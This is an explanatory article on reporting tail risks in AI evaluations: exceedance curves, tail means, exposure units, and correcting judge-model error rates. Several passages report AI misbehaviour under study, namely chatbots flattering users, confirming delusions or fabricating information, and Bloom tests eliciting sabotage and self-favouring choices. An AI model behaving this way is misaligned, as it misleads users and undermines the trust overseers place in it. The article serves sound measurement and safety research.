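# Reporting Tail Probabilities and Exceedance Frequencies in AI Capability and Misuse Evaluations

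## What a pass rate hides and what can be reported instead

In an evaluation of an AI system, someone gives the system a set of inputs and a grader scores its responses. Companies, researchers and government institutes run evaluations to learn what a system can do, such as repair faulty software or explain a dangerous chemical synthesis, and how it behaves, such as whether it refuses to explain that synthesis to a stranger. Most evaluations report a single number, the share of runs that passed. That number is enough for many purposes, but it is a poor guide to rare and serious outcomes. For those, evaluators can use measures that describe the tail of a distribution of outcomes, the far end where the rare and extreme values lie. Engineers and financial risk managers developed most of these measures well before today's chatbots.

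An input is whatever the system receives, such as a question, a conversation so far, or a task together with tools and a simulated computer. A run is one execution of the system on one input, ending in an output. The grader is the person, program or model that scores the run. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the input a "task" and the run a "trial". It also compares the kinds of grader. Code is fast and reproducible but brittle. A second language model can grade open-ended answers but needs calibration against people. Human experts set the standard for quality but are slow and expensive.

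Some graders return only pass or fail. Others return a severity score, which measures how bad the outcome was or, in a capability test, how much capability it showed. A pass mark then converts the score to pass or fail. The pass rate is the fraction of runs that pass, so it omits how far each score was from the pass mark. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a mean success rate for agents, AI systems that act through software tools, treats a harmless formatting error and the deletion of files as the same failure.

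### Which input arrives, and which output

Two rounds of the same evaluation can give different results for two reasons. The inputs may differ, since any set of test inputs is a selection from the many more that someone could have written. The outputs may also differ for identical inputs, because a language model normally draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution. According to Anthropic, a system may succeed 90% of the time on one task and 50% on another, and it may fail a task that it passed in the previous round.

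Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on question i as sᵢ = xᵢ + εᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's average score on that question over endless repetitions and εᵢ is the random deviation of one answer's score from that average. The variance of a score is then the sum of two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the sampling of answers. If answers are scored 0 or 1 and the questions range evenly from impossible (xᵢ = 0) to trivial (xᵢ = 1), the first part is 1/12 and the second is 1/6, so two thirds of the variance comes from the sampling of answers.

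Tests with similar pass rates can differ in how much results vary between questions and how much they vary when a model repeats the same question. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes two tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. On the task made up of word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but their results varied more from question to question. On the task that asks whether an argument is logically valid, results varied less between questions, but the models were less consistent when given the same question again.

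For rare events the quantity to hold on to is the elicitation probability: the probability that one fixed input produces the event when someone samples the output again and again. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define it as

p(x) = E[1{B(o) = 1}],

where o is an output sampled for input x, and B(o) equals 1 if that output shows the behaviour in question. To estimate it, one samples the input 1,000 times, say, counts the outputs that show the behaviour and divides by 1,000. Jones and colleagues found that many inputs have values that are small but not zero, below 0.01 for instance, and that this holds even for inputs that the model refuses on most attempts. One run per input would record nearly all of these as passes.

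Suppose the event occurs in 1% of all runs. It could be that 1 input in 100 produces it every time and the other 99 never do, or that every input produces it 1% of the time. With one run per input, an evaluator can't tell which is true. But if a user picks an input at random and sends it 25 times, the chance of seeing the event at least once is 1% in the first case and 22% in the second.

Some evaluators remove randomness from a model's output by using greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token. Miller advises against reducing randomness just to get steadier scores, because doing so changes the quantity being measured. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across questions. Removing the randomness raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4.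 The effect is more severe for rare events, since a single-token answer with a probability of 1% never appears under greedy decoding.

### Two systems with the same pass rate

Two hypothetical systems, A and B, each complete 1,000 runs. The grader scores each run's severity from 0 (harmless) to 10 (the worst outcome on the scale), and a run passes if it scores below 2.

| Severity score | Runs of A | Runs of B |
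|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 950 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

Both systems pass 95% of their 1,000 runs, and both have a mean severity of 0.2. A's failures total 50 × 4 = 200 points, and B's total 20 × 2 + 20 × 3 + 10 × 10 = 200. But ten of B's runs reached the top of the scale, while none of A's scored above 4.

The exceedance probability puts this difference into a number. Choose a threshold τ, the severity score at or above which a run counts as the event of interest. Then

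p(τ) = P(S ≥ τ),

where S is the severity score of a run whose input comes from a stated distribution of inputs. The estimate is the number of runs that score τ or more, divided by the number of all runs. At τ = 7, A has no events in 1,000 runs and B has 10, which is 1%. (Zero events do not establish a probability of zero; how much they leave open is a matter of confidence limits.)

The exceedance probability is also the average, over the distribution of inputs, of each input's elicitation probability at that threshold, so it depends on the inputs as well as the system. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) states this dependence explicitly and fixes a severity score (in one case the length of the response in tokens), a threshold and a mathematically defined distribution of prompts. Because the models decode greedily, all the randomness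 in the paper's figures comes from the prompts. The paper says its results should be treated as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

A single threshold can still be chosen to make either system look better. The exceedance curve plots p(τ) at every threshold τ. For A, the curve is 5% for thresholds above 0 up to and including 4, then drops to zero. For B, it is 5% up to 2, 3% from there up to 3, and 1% from there up to 10. The curves cross, so B looks better at threshold 4, with 1% against A's 5%, but worse at threshold 7, with 1% against 0%. Two people could reasonably choose different systems from the same 2,000 runs if one cares mainly about moderate harm and the other mainly about catastrophe.

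The mean could not distinguish A from B because exceedance curves with different shapes can have the same area underneath. When scores cannot be negative, that area equals the mean severity, which is 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 for A and 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.03 + 7 × 0.01 = 0.2 for B.

### Quantiles and tail means

One can read the curve in the other direction, by fixing a share of runs and asking for the severity. The quantile at level q is the smallest score that at least a share q of runs do not exceed:

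Q(q) = min{s : P(S ≤ s) ≥ q}.

The 99% quantile is 4 for A and 3 for B. B's is lower only because its ten worst runs make up exactly 1% of the total, so the other runs are just enough to reach 99%. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, call this the lower quantile and distinguish it from the upper quantile, which requires strictly more than the share q of runs to score at or below it. The upper 99% quantile is 4 for A and 10 for B. The two definitions agree for smooth distributions, but severity scores are often whole numbers, so two analysts using different software can in good faith report 3 and 10 for B from the same thousand runs.

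A deeper defect of quantiles is that they don't reflect how serious the worst cases are. Acerbi and Tasche had already pointed this out in *Expected Shortfall* (2001) about "value-at-risk", the quantile banks used to state their possible losses, which is only the smallest loss among the worst cases. If the scale had run to 1,000 and B's ten worst runs had scored 1,000 each, B's lower 99% quantile would still be 3.

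Their replacement is the average of the worst cases, the tail mean (other names are expected shortfall and conditional value-at-risk). In finance bad outcomes are low values of profit, so the signs need reversing for severity scores. Sort the n runs from worst to mildest, S₁ ≥ S₂ ≥ … ≥ Sₙ, choose a fraction α, let w be αn rounded down to a whole number, and average the first w:

T(α) = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_w) / w.

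For the worst 5% of runs, w is 50 and the tail mean is 200/50 = 4 for both systems. For the worst 2%, it is 4 for A and 6.5 for B, and for the worst 1%, it is 4 for A and 10 for B. For the worst 10%, it is 2 for both. A tail mean is therefore nearly meaningless without its fraction, and some fractions, such as 5% and 10% here, hide the difference between A and B as completely as the pass rate did.

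Tied scores set a trap here. It is tempting to compute the tail mean as the average of all runs at or above the quantile. For B at the 99% level, with the lower quantile at 3, this takes in 30 runs instead of 10 and gives 5.3 instead of 10. At the 95% level the lower quantile is 0, so the shortcut takes in all 1,000 runs and gives back the plain mean. The exact definition counts only as much of the tied group as the fraction needs:

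T(α) = (1/α) × ( E[S · 1{S > Q}] + Q × (α − P(S > Q)) ), with Q = Q(1 − α).

For B at α = 2%, Q is 3. The ten runs above it contribute 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the further 1% of runs needed to reach 2% contributes 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. Dividing the total, 0.13, by 0.02 gives 6.5, which matches the direct average. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) show that this quantity does not depend on the quantile convention, and that the average of the worst runs converges to it as the sample grows. A sample quantile need not converge when the distribution has a gap exactly at the chosen level, as B's does at 99%.

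### From a probability to a count

An exceedance probability is a proportion between 0 and 1. An exceedance frequency is the expected number of events per unit of exposure, such as a conversation turn, a user, an attempt or a day, and it can exceed 1. If system B received the same mix of inputs in real use as in its test, and each turn behaved like one run, an exceedance probability of 1% at threshold 7 would mean an expected 1,000 events per 100,000 turns. At 5 million turns a day, that would be 50,000 events a day.

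Older engineering fields mostly state risks in this second form. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a textbook page, notes that engineers generally express the probability of an undesired event per unit of time, such as per year. Rabanser and colleagues' examples include the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

The expected count is a different thing from the chance that anything happens at all. If each of n independent uses produces the event with probability p, then all n go by without it with probability (1 − p)^n, and so

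P(at least one event in n uses) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 1% and n = 100, the expected number of events is 1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A tester who ran system B only 100 times would therefore have about a 37% chance of seeing no result at 7 or above, and might well then conclude that B was the safer system. Jones and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale, since evaluation sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of inputs while deployed models process billions a day.

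The formula requires p to be the same for every use. For n different inputs, Jones and colleagues use 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of input i. If every use has a new input drawn independently from the same distribution, averaging over the possible draws gives the simple formula again, with the exceedance probability as p. If one input is repeated, the simple formula holds only with that input's own elicitation probability, and using the overall average instead will usually overstate the chance for a randomly chosen input. The 1% and the 22% above are the lowest and highest possible values for 25 attempts at an average rate of 1%.

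### Where the measures come from

The exceedance curve is well established in nuclear engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They write each scenario as a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of scenario, likelihood and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. To draw the curve, they list the scenarios in order of damage and add up the likelihoods starting from the worst, which gives the probability of at least each level of damage. The result is a staircase like those of A and B, which they then smooth. They thought the best-known curves of this kind were those in the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government analysis of accidents in commercial nuclear plants.

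Kaplan and Garrick objected to defining risk as probability times consequence, because the product equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. They wrote that "a single number is not a big enough concept" and that describing risk takes a curve. They added that when two designs have differently shaped curves, it is hard to say which risk is larger. Assigning a weight to each level of damage and taking the average gives an answer, but loses a great deal of information.

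Researchers still multiply probability by severity, sometimes citing Kaplan and Garrick for the idea. Rabanser and colleagues credit them for a safety score of 1 − P(violation) × E[severity given a violation]. If every failed run counts as a violation and severity is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, systems A and B both score 1 − 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.98. Reporting the two factors separately does not distinguish the systems, since both factors are equal too. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, averaging would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. But their safety score averages severity across violations, so it can also hide rare catastrophic violations among milder ones.

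In the 1981 paper, "frequency" means the outcome of repeated trials, and "probability" means a degree of belief. In those terms, B's 1% at threshold 7 is a frequency, and a probability describes how sure someone is of that figure. Kaplan and Garrick therefore recommended a family of curves, one for each level of confidence, instead of a single curve.

Research on offensive text from language models used an early version of such measures. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected about 100,000 sentence openings from English web pages, had five models continue each one 25 times, and scored the continuations from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a commercial detector of rude or disrespectful comments. They reported expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability. The first is the highest score among an opening's 25 continuations, averaged over openings. The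 second is the share of openings with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more. Depending on the model, that share was between 44% and 60% for openings that were not themselves toxic and between 82% and 90% for toxic ones. Gehman and colleagues read the Perspective score as the probability that a text is toxic, so a 0.9 means more certainty than a 0.6 but not necessarily worse language. The expected maximum is therefore only loosely a measure of severity.

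In the notation used so far, toxicity probability is the average over openings of 1 − (1 − p(x))^25, where p(x) is the opening's elicitation probability at threshold 0.5. The result depends heavily on the number of continuations, here 25. *Aya Model* (2024), which applies both measures to a multilingual model, notes that they rise with this number. The plain share of toxic outputs, which *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) presents alongside them as "toxic fraction", does not inherently do so. For the early model GPT-2, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 4.2% of single outputs scored above 0.5, whereas Gehman and colleagues' figure for GPT-2 on non-toxic openings was 48%. The experiments differ, so one figure can't be converted into the other, but sampling 25 continuations can produce a gap this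 large. If every opening had an elicitation probability of 4.2%, 66% of openings would yield at least one toxic continuation in 25.

Later users have not always followed the definition. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports a toxicity probability of 21.67% for the open model Mistral 7B on non-toxic inputs, but describes this measure as the average toxicity score over several outputs. Under the 2020 definition, the figure would mean that about one input in five produced at least one toxic output, which is quite different from an average score of 0.22.

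In the original paper, Gehman and colleagues compared several remedies, including PPLM, which steers a model with a toxicity classifier as it generates text. PPLM was so slow that they sampled only 10 continuations per opening. It had the best result, with at least one toxic continuation for 17% of non-toxic openings, against 23% for the runner-up, further training on non-toxic text. If the 17% does rest on 10 continuations, the figure at 25 continuations could be anywhere from 17% to 37%, and PPLM's lead may come from the smaller number of tries.

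## Defining the event, the unit of exposure and the grading

Two teams can run the same system on the same inputs and report very different rates of serious outcomes if they set different severity thresholds for an event, divide the events by different totals, or use graders that make different mistakes. Teams make these choices before the first run, and each can change the reported rate by a factor of ten.

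### Severity scales, anchors and thresholds

A severity scale may be ordinal or numerical. On an ordinal scale, a 4 is worse than a 3, but the scale doesn't define how much worse. On a numerical scale, such as money lost or files deleted, equal differences stand for equal amounts. An exceedance probability depends only on the order of the levels, whereas a mean or a tail mean also depends on the distances between them. If the top level of the scale for systems A and B had been numbered 20 instead of 10, B's mean severity would have been 0.3 instead of 0.2 for the same runs. A's mean would have stayed at 0.2, and the share of B's runs at the top level would still have been 1%. Most scales for the behaviour of AI systems are probably ordinal, even when their levels are numbered, so a rate at or above a named level is safer to report than an average.

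An anchor is a written description of what earns a given level. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied how often conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude risk distorting a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, and rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, a mild case is one in which the AI flatters the user or lets a small factual error pass. In a moderate case it validates questionable beliefs or gives biased information, and in a severe case it confirms delusions or supplies fabricated information. Many of the anchors include a sample phrase from a user or from the AI. Unlike a bare instruction to rate severity from 0 to 3, these anchors give a grader a description to check against the transcript.

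These anchors also have weaknesses that are hard to avoid. The severe level for beliefs groups confirming a delusion with making up information, and the two may do very different amounts of harm. The levels for delegated decisions depend partly on how many decisions the user hands over, so a long conversation has more chances to reach the top level than a short one.

Anthropic's Bloom, a tool that generates and grades tests automatically, converts scores on a scale into a rate (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., *Bloom*, 2025). A researcher describes a behaviour, such as sabotage or going along with a user's delusions. One model then writes scenarios meant to elicit the behaviour and plays them through with the model under test, and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for "behavior presence". The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score 7 or more. This is an exceedance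 probability over Bloom's scenarios, not the elicitation probability of one fixed input. The post's chart captions and Anthropic's announcement of the tool both specify 7 or more, although one sentence in the post describes the score as exceeding the threshold, which would mean 8 or more on a scale of whole numbers.

The judge scores presence, or how much the model exhibited the behaviour, which is not quite the same as severity. An unmistakable act of petty sabotage could score higher than a half-hidden one with grave consequences. Estimating the rate of grave consequences requires a scale whose anchors describe consequences.

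The elicitation rate can depend heavily on the cut-off. In one set of 50 runs, on a model that the researchers had deliberately given a quirk, 60% scored 1 to 3 and 24% scored 7 to 9, according to Bloom's written summary. The rate would then be about 24% with a cut-off of 7 and 40% with a cut-off of 4.

When exceedance curves cross, as those of A and B do, an analyst who picks the threshold after seeing the scores can unintentionally favour one system. Even if the systems are equally good, chance will often produce a difference at one or more of ten thresholds. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents this selection bias. Reporting the neighbouring thresholds too shows how much the result depends on the grader's strictness. Suppose 15% of runs score 6 or more, 9% score 7 or more and 4% score 8 or more. The correct rate at 7 is 4% if the grader scores every run one point too high, and 15%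 if it scores every run one point too low.

Gupta and colleagues checked their judge against 40 transcripts that they had scored by hand. The best judge model, Claude Opus 4.1, had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so a judge that consistently scored two points too high could still do well. They also grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), and found that the judge and humans agreed most often on the low and high groups. This comparison is more relevant to the elicitation rate because the high group starts exactly at the cut-off. But the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, so there were only three or four for each.

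### What to count the events against

Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for a week, each holding five conversations of ten turns. The event occurs in 30 turns, which fall in 12 conversations held by 6 people.

| Unit of exposure | Units with an event | All units | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 30 | 50,000 | 0.06% |
| Conversation | 12 | 5,000 | 0.24% |
| User, over the week | 6 | 1,000 | 0.60% |

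The rate per user is ten times the rate per turn, although the events are the same. Had the 30 events happened to 30 different people, the rate per turn would still be 0.06% and the rate per user would be 3%. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how the events cluster:

events per affected user = (rate per turn × turns per user) / (rate per user).

Here that is 0.0006 × 50 / 0.006 = 5. A rate per user also needs a stated period, because more users will have had at least one event after a month than after a week.

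OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates per weekly active user and per message. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the figures were 0.15% and 0.03%. For suicidal planning or intent, they were 0.15% and 0.05%, but the user figure counts explicit signs while the message figure also includes implicit ones. All six figures describe what users wrote and don't measure how often ChatGPT then responded badly, which is a different event with a different rate.

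Sharma and colleagues use the conversation as the unit of exposure in their study of 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. Severe potential for distorting beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Severe potential for distorting value judgments and for distorting actions was rarer, but each still appeared in more than 1 in 10,000. About 1 in 300 conversations showed a severely vulnerable user, which they treat as a risk factor rather than a harm. They calculate that 0.076% would be about 76,000 conversations a day, assuming a daily total of 100 million.

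A lower threshold gives a much higher rate. The closer analysis of distorted beliefs drew on 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe. If those were all the conversations at that level, the rate was 0.48%, more than six times the rate for severe cases alone. The rate also varies by subject. Moderate or severe distortion of any of the three types occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and below 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. These rates are conditional and apply only to conversations on the given subject.

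Sharma and colleagues used the conversation as their unit of exposure because privacy rules limited them to single transcripts. As a result, they can't tell whether 1,000 severe conversations came from 1,000 people or from 50. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found signs of harm involving beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and involving actions in 0.018%. They regard these figures as probable lower bounds, partly because a user who regrets following the AI's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

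OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% are close in value but differ in both event and unit of exposure. The first is the share of weekly users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the second is the share of conversations in which the AI confirmed delusions or supplied fabrications.

Counting outputs can mislead when many people see the same output. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest measures the share of views, not of posts, that go to content breaking its rules. If 1 in 1,000 posts breaks a rule and those posts get 5% of all views, the rate is 0.1% per post and 5% per view.

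An automated Bloom run ends once the behaviour has appeared or the conversation has reached its maximum number of turns. Runs that contain the event therefore tend to be shorter, and a rate per turn would depend on the maximum the researcher set. A rate per conversation, reported with that maximum, is easier to interpret. More turns do not always mean more events. When Gupta and colleagues tested whether models favour themselves in choices they should make neutrally, the behaviour tended to be rarer in conversations longer than one turn, because a model could take back its first answer.

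### When most of the flags are wrong

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real events that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags, and its specificity is one minus that rate. Suppose a grader scores a million runs of a system whose true event rate is 1 in 10,000. The grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be excellent for most purposes.

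| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless runs | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All runs | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The grader flags 0.109% of runs, 11 times the true rate, and only about 8% of its flags are real.

False positives cause almost all of this error. If the grader caught every real event, the number of flags would only rise from 1,090 to 1,100, but halving its false-positive rate would reduce the number to 590. Dobi and colleagues show that for rare events the relative error is approximately f/θ − (1 − r + f), where θ is the true rate, r the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate. The first term can grow without limit as events become rarer, but missed events can lower the estimate by at most 100%.

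For common events, the raw rate can be too low instead. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives the true rate at which false positives and misses cancel, f/(f + 1 − r), which is about 1% for the grader above. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below this value and too low when it is above. Near this value, a poor grader can produce an accurate total by luck. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge model made 8 false positives and 16 misses, yet the measured rate was only 4 percentage points too low.

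False positives also hide improvement. If developers cut the true rate tenfold, to 1 in 100,000, the share of flagged runs would fall only from 0.109% to 0.101%. As long as a grader is more likely to flag real events than harmless runs, the measured rate can't fall below the false-positive rate. An exceedance curve that levels off at high thresholds may therefore reflect only grader errors.

Errors between neighbouring levels of a scale have a similar effect. In the disempowerment study, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This suggests that large errors are rare, but one-level errors still matter because moderate cases far outnumber severe ones. If 0.40% of conversations are moderate and the grader rates one in ten of them as severe, it adds 0.04 percentage points to a severe rate of 0.076%. The interval that Sharma and colleagues give for their rate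 of actual distortion of beliefs, 0.045% to 0.052%, is narrow because the sample was so large. It has the width expected from sampling error alone, so it does not account for grader error.

### Correcting the rate

If someone knows the grader's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rate. The share p of flagged runs consists of the real events that the grader catches and the harmless runs that it flags by mistake:

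p = rθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (r − f)θ.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (r − f).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, proposed in 1978 for diagnostic and screening tests. Lee and colleagues apply it to model graders, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). In the worked example p is 0.0010899, so θ = (0.0010899 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001) = 0.0000899 / 0.899 = 0.0001, which is the true rate of 1 in 10,000.

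In practice, evaluators estimate the error rates from a calibration set, a collection of runs that people have labelled and the grader has also scored. Suppose this set holds 1,000 harmless runs, and p and r are known exactly. The grader has a 37% chance of flagging none of the runs, in which case the estimate of f is zero and the corrected rate is 0.121%, about 12 times too high. It also has a 37% chance of producing exactly one false positive, which gives the right answer. In the remaining 26% of cases, it flags two or more runs and the corrected rate is negative.

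Enlarging the calibration set reduces the error only slowly. With 10,000 harmless runs, the standard error of the corrected rate is still about 0.035 percentage points, or 3.5 times the true rate. Reducing it to a quarter of the true rate would take about 2 million harmless runs. A random sample of that size would contain about 200 real events, so labelling it would measure the rate directly, without the grader.

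Lee and colleagues' formula for the variance of the corrected rate shows where the trouble lies:

Var = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²,

where n is the number of runs in the test, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless runs and real events in the calibration set. For rare events (1 − θ)² is nearly 1, while θ² is tiny, here one in a hundred million. Almost all of the calibration effort should therefore go into harmless runs. Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval, which they cut off at 0 and 1. If the grader flags 1 of 1,000 harmless calibration runs and 90 of 100 real events, and the test is very large, that interval runs from 0 to about 0.2%. It includes the true rate, but also rates twenty times higher.

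Negative corrected rates do occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* concerns systems that recommend items from a catalogue but sometimes invent one. For a film catalogue, the estimate of specificity rested on only 3 labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a better example of reporting. It gives its grader's sensitivity (61 of 70) and specificity (91 of 94) as counts. It then repeats the whole calculation 10,000 times, each time redrawing the sampled papers and both error rates at random, so the interval also reflects uncertainty about the grader. But 3 false positives in 94 is a rate of about 3%, which would make such a grader useless for events that occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

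*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines reusing one model's calibration set to correct another model's rate. In a test on biology questions, this correction ranked the wrong model first with high confidence, because the judge's accuracy differed between the two models. Fiedler recommends checking whether the denominator r − f, known as Youden's J, is small, since a small J magnifies every other error, and whether it differs between the models. For rare events, these checks are not enough. The grader in the worked example has a high J, 0.899, and its correction still fails. If its false-positive rate were 0.12% on a second model's outputs instead of 0.1%, J would hardly change, but the shared correction would overstate that model's rate by 0.02 percentage points, twice the rate to be measured.

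PPI++, another correction method, starts from the rate that people found in the calibration set and uses the model grader to refine it. According to Fiedler, it is more stable than Rogan-Gladen when J is low. It helps little with rare events, because 1,000 randomly chosen runs have a 90% chance of containing no event when the rate is 1 in 10,000. Calibration sets for rare events therefore usually contain a much higher proportion of events than real use does. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes a method that needs fewer labels than Rogan-Gladen. However, it finds that when the mix of good and bad answers differs between calibration and test, its own method is off by up to 14 percentage points, while Rogan-Gladen stays nearly unbiased.

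That advantage holds only if the grader's error rates are the same in both sets. A calibration set whose harmless examples are mostly borderline cases will overstate the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, which makes the correction too large. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by sampling their validation items the same way as the items they measure. At Pinterest they normally report the uncorrected rate, and apply the correction when the estimated false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. In the worked example, the false-positive rate is 92% of the measured rate.

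### Reviewing the flags and some of the rest

When the correction is too uncertain, people can read every flagged run. This removes the false positives, provided the reviewers are right, and leaves only the events that the grader missed. To estimate those, the reviewers also read a random sample of unflagged runs. If they confirm c flags and find k events among m sampled runs, the estimate is

θ = (c + U × k/m) / N,

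where U is the number of unflagged runs and N the number of all runs. In the worked example the reviewers would read 1,090 flagged runs and confirm 90. If they also read 5,000 of the unflagged runs, they would most likely find nothing, because only 10 of the 998,910 contain an event. Their estimate would be 90 per million, close to the true 100. But finding none in 5,000 still leaves room, at 95% confidence, for a rate of about 3 in 5,000, or some 600 missed events per million runs. To bring that allowance down to 90 they would have to read about 33,000.

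*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) carries out such a check. A language model labelled conversations between programmers as toxic or not, and a second program flagged the labels most likely to be wrong. Reviewers then read 5,000 of the 122,883 unflagged conversations. Among the 4,800 labelled non-toxic, they found 4 toxic ones, or 0.083%, with a 95% interval from 0.023% to 0.213%. This is the share of non-toxic labels that are wrong. The paper calls it a false-negative rate, but that term normally means the share of toxic conversations that the model missed. If nearly all the unflagged conversations were labelled non-toxic, about 100 toxic ones remain among them, and possibly as many as 260.

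In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of review to Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. They looked for conversations with signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in which Ash failed to offer crisis resources, such as a helpline. A judge model flagged 800 of 20,000 conversations. Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught 456 of these, and clinicians reviewed the other 344. The clinicians confirmed a risk in 80 and found that Ash had offered no resources in 3.

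Those 3 failures are 0.38% of the 800 flagged conversations, 0.015% of all conversations, and 3.75% of the confirmed risks that the classifier had missed. The threshold for flagging also differed between the two months. The judge scored each conversation four times, and a conversation counted as flagged if it received at least one flag in September or at least three in December. Applying the December rule to both months leaves 482 flagged conversations, including all 3 failures, which raises the rate from 0.38% to 0.62%.

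Clinicians also read 600 conversations chosen at random, without knowing the judge's verdict. Six contained a real risk. The judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless conversations. Its sensitivity in this sample was 100%, but with only six cases the 95% interval reaches down to 54%. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that if sensitivity were 54%, the 3 failures found would imply about 5.5 in total, or 0.028% of all conversations. This assumes that Ash fails equally often in the conversations the judge missed and those it caught, but Ash may well miss hints that were too veiled for the judge. The random sample gives an upper limit of 0.50% without that assumption, because it contained no failures.

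A plain random sample of unflagged runs is an inefficient way to find missed events. The system that Dobi and colleagues describe gives items with high risk scores a greater chance of selection, then weights each selected item by the inverse of that chance to keep the estimate unbiased. Suppose 8 of the 10 missed events in the worked example are among 10,000 runs that scored just below the threshold. Reviewers who read 2,500 of those runs and 2,500 of the others would expect to find 2 events in the first group, each with a weight of 4. A plain random sample of 5,000 runs would find 0.05 events on average. Every run needs some chance of selection, because the estimate would otherwise omit any events among the excluded runs.

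Reviewers make mistakes too. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, while those who reviewed Ash agreed on 97% of conversations. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form showed reviewers the judge's verdict, which pulls their labels towards it.

### Reducing false positives at the source

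*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports on model graders at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers and pupils. Over six months the graders recorded 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations. A second model re-examined these failures and failed to corroborate 94% of them, though this disagreement does not prove that the graders were wrong. A later review of 4,002 flags on artificial test cases found only 24 real failures, or 0.6%.

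The team then chose a judge model separately for each kind of failure, rewrote the grading instructions to reserve a fail for clear and material cases, and often counted a failure only if several runs of the same judge all agreed. On the same test cases, the number of flags fell to 88, of which 43 (49%) were real failures. Rohlfs and colleagues caution that they had tuned the graders on these cases and that the two reviews followed different procedures. The new graders also caught every one of 570 deliberately blatant failures, but the paper does not measure how many milder failures they miss.

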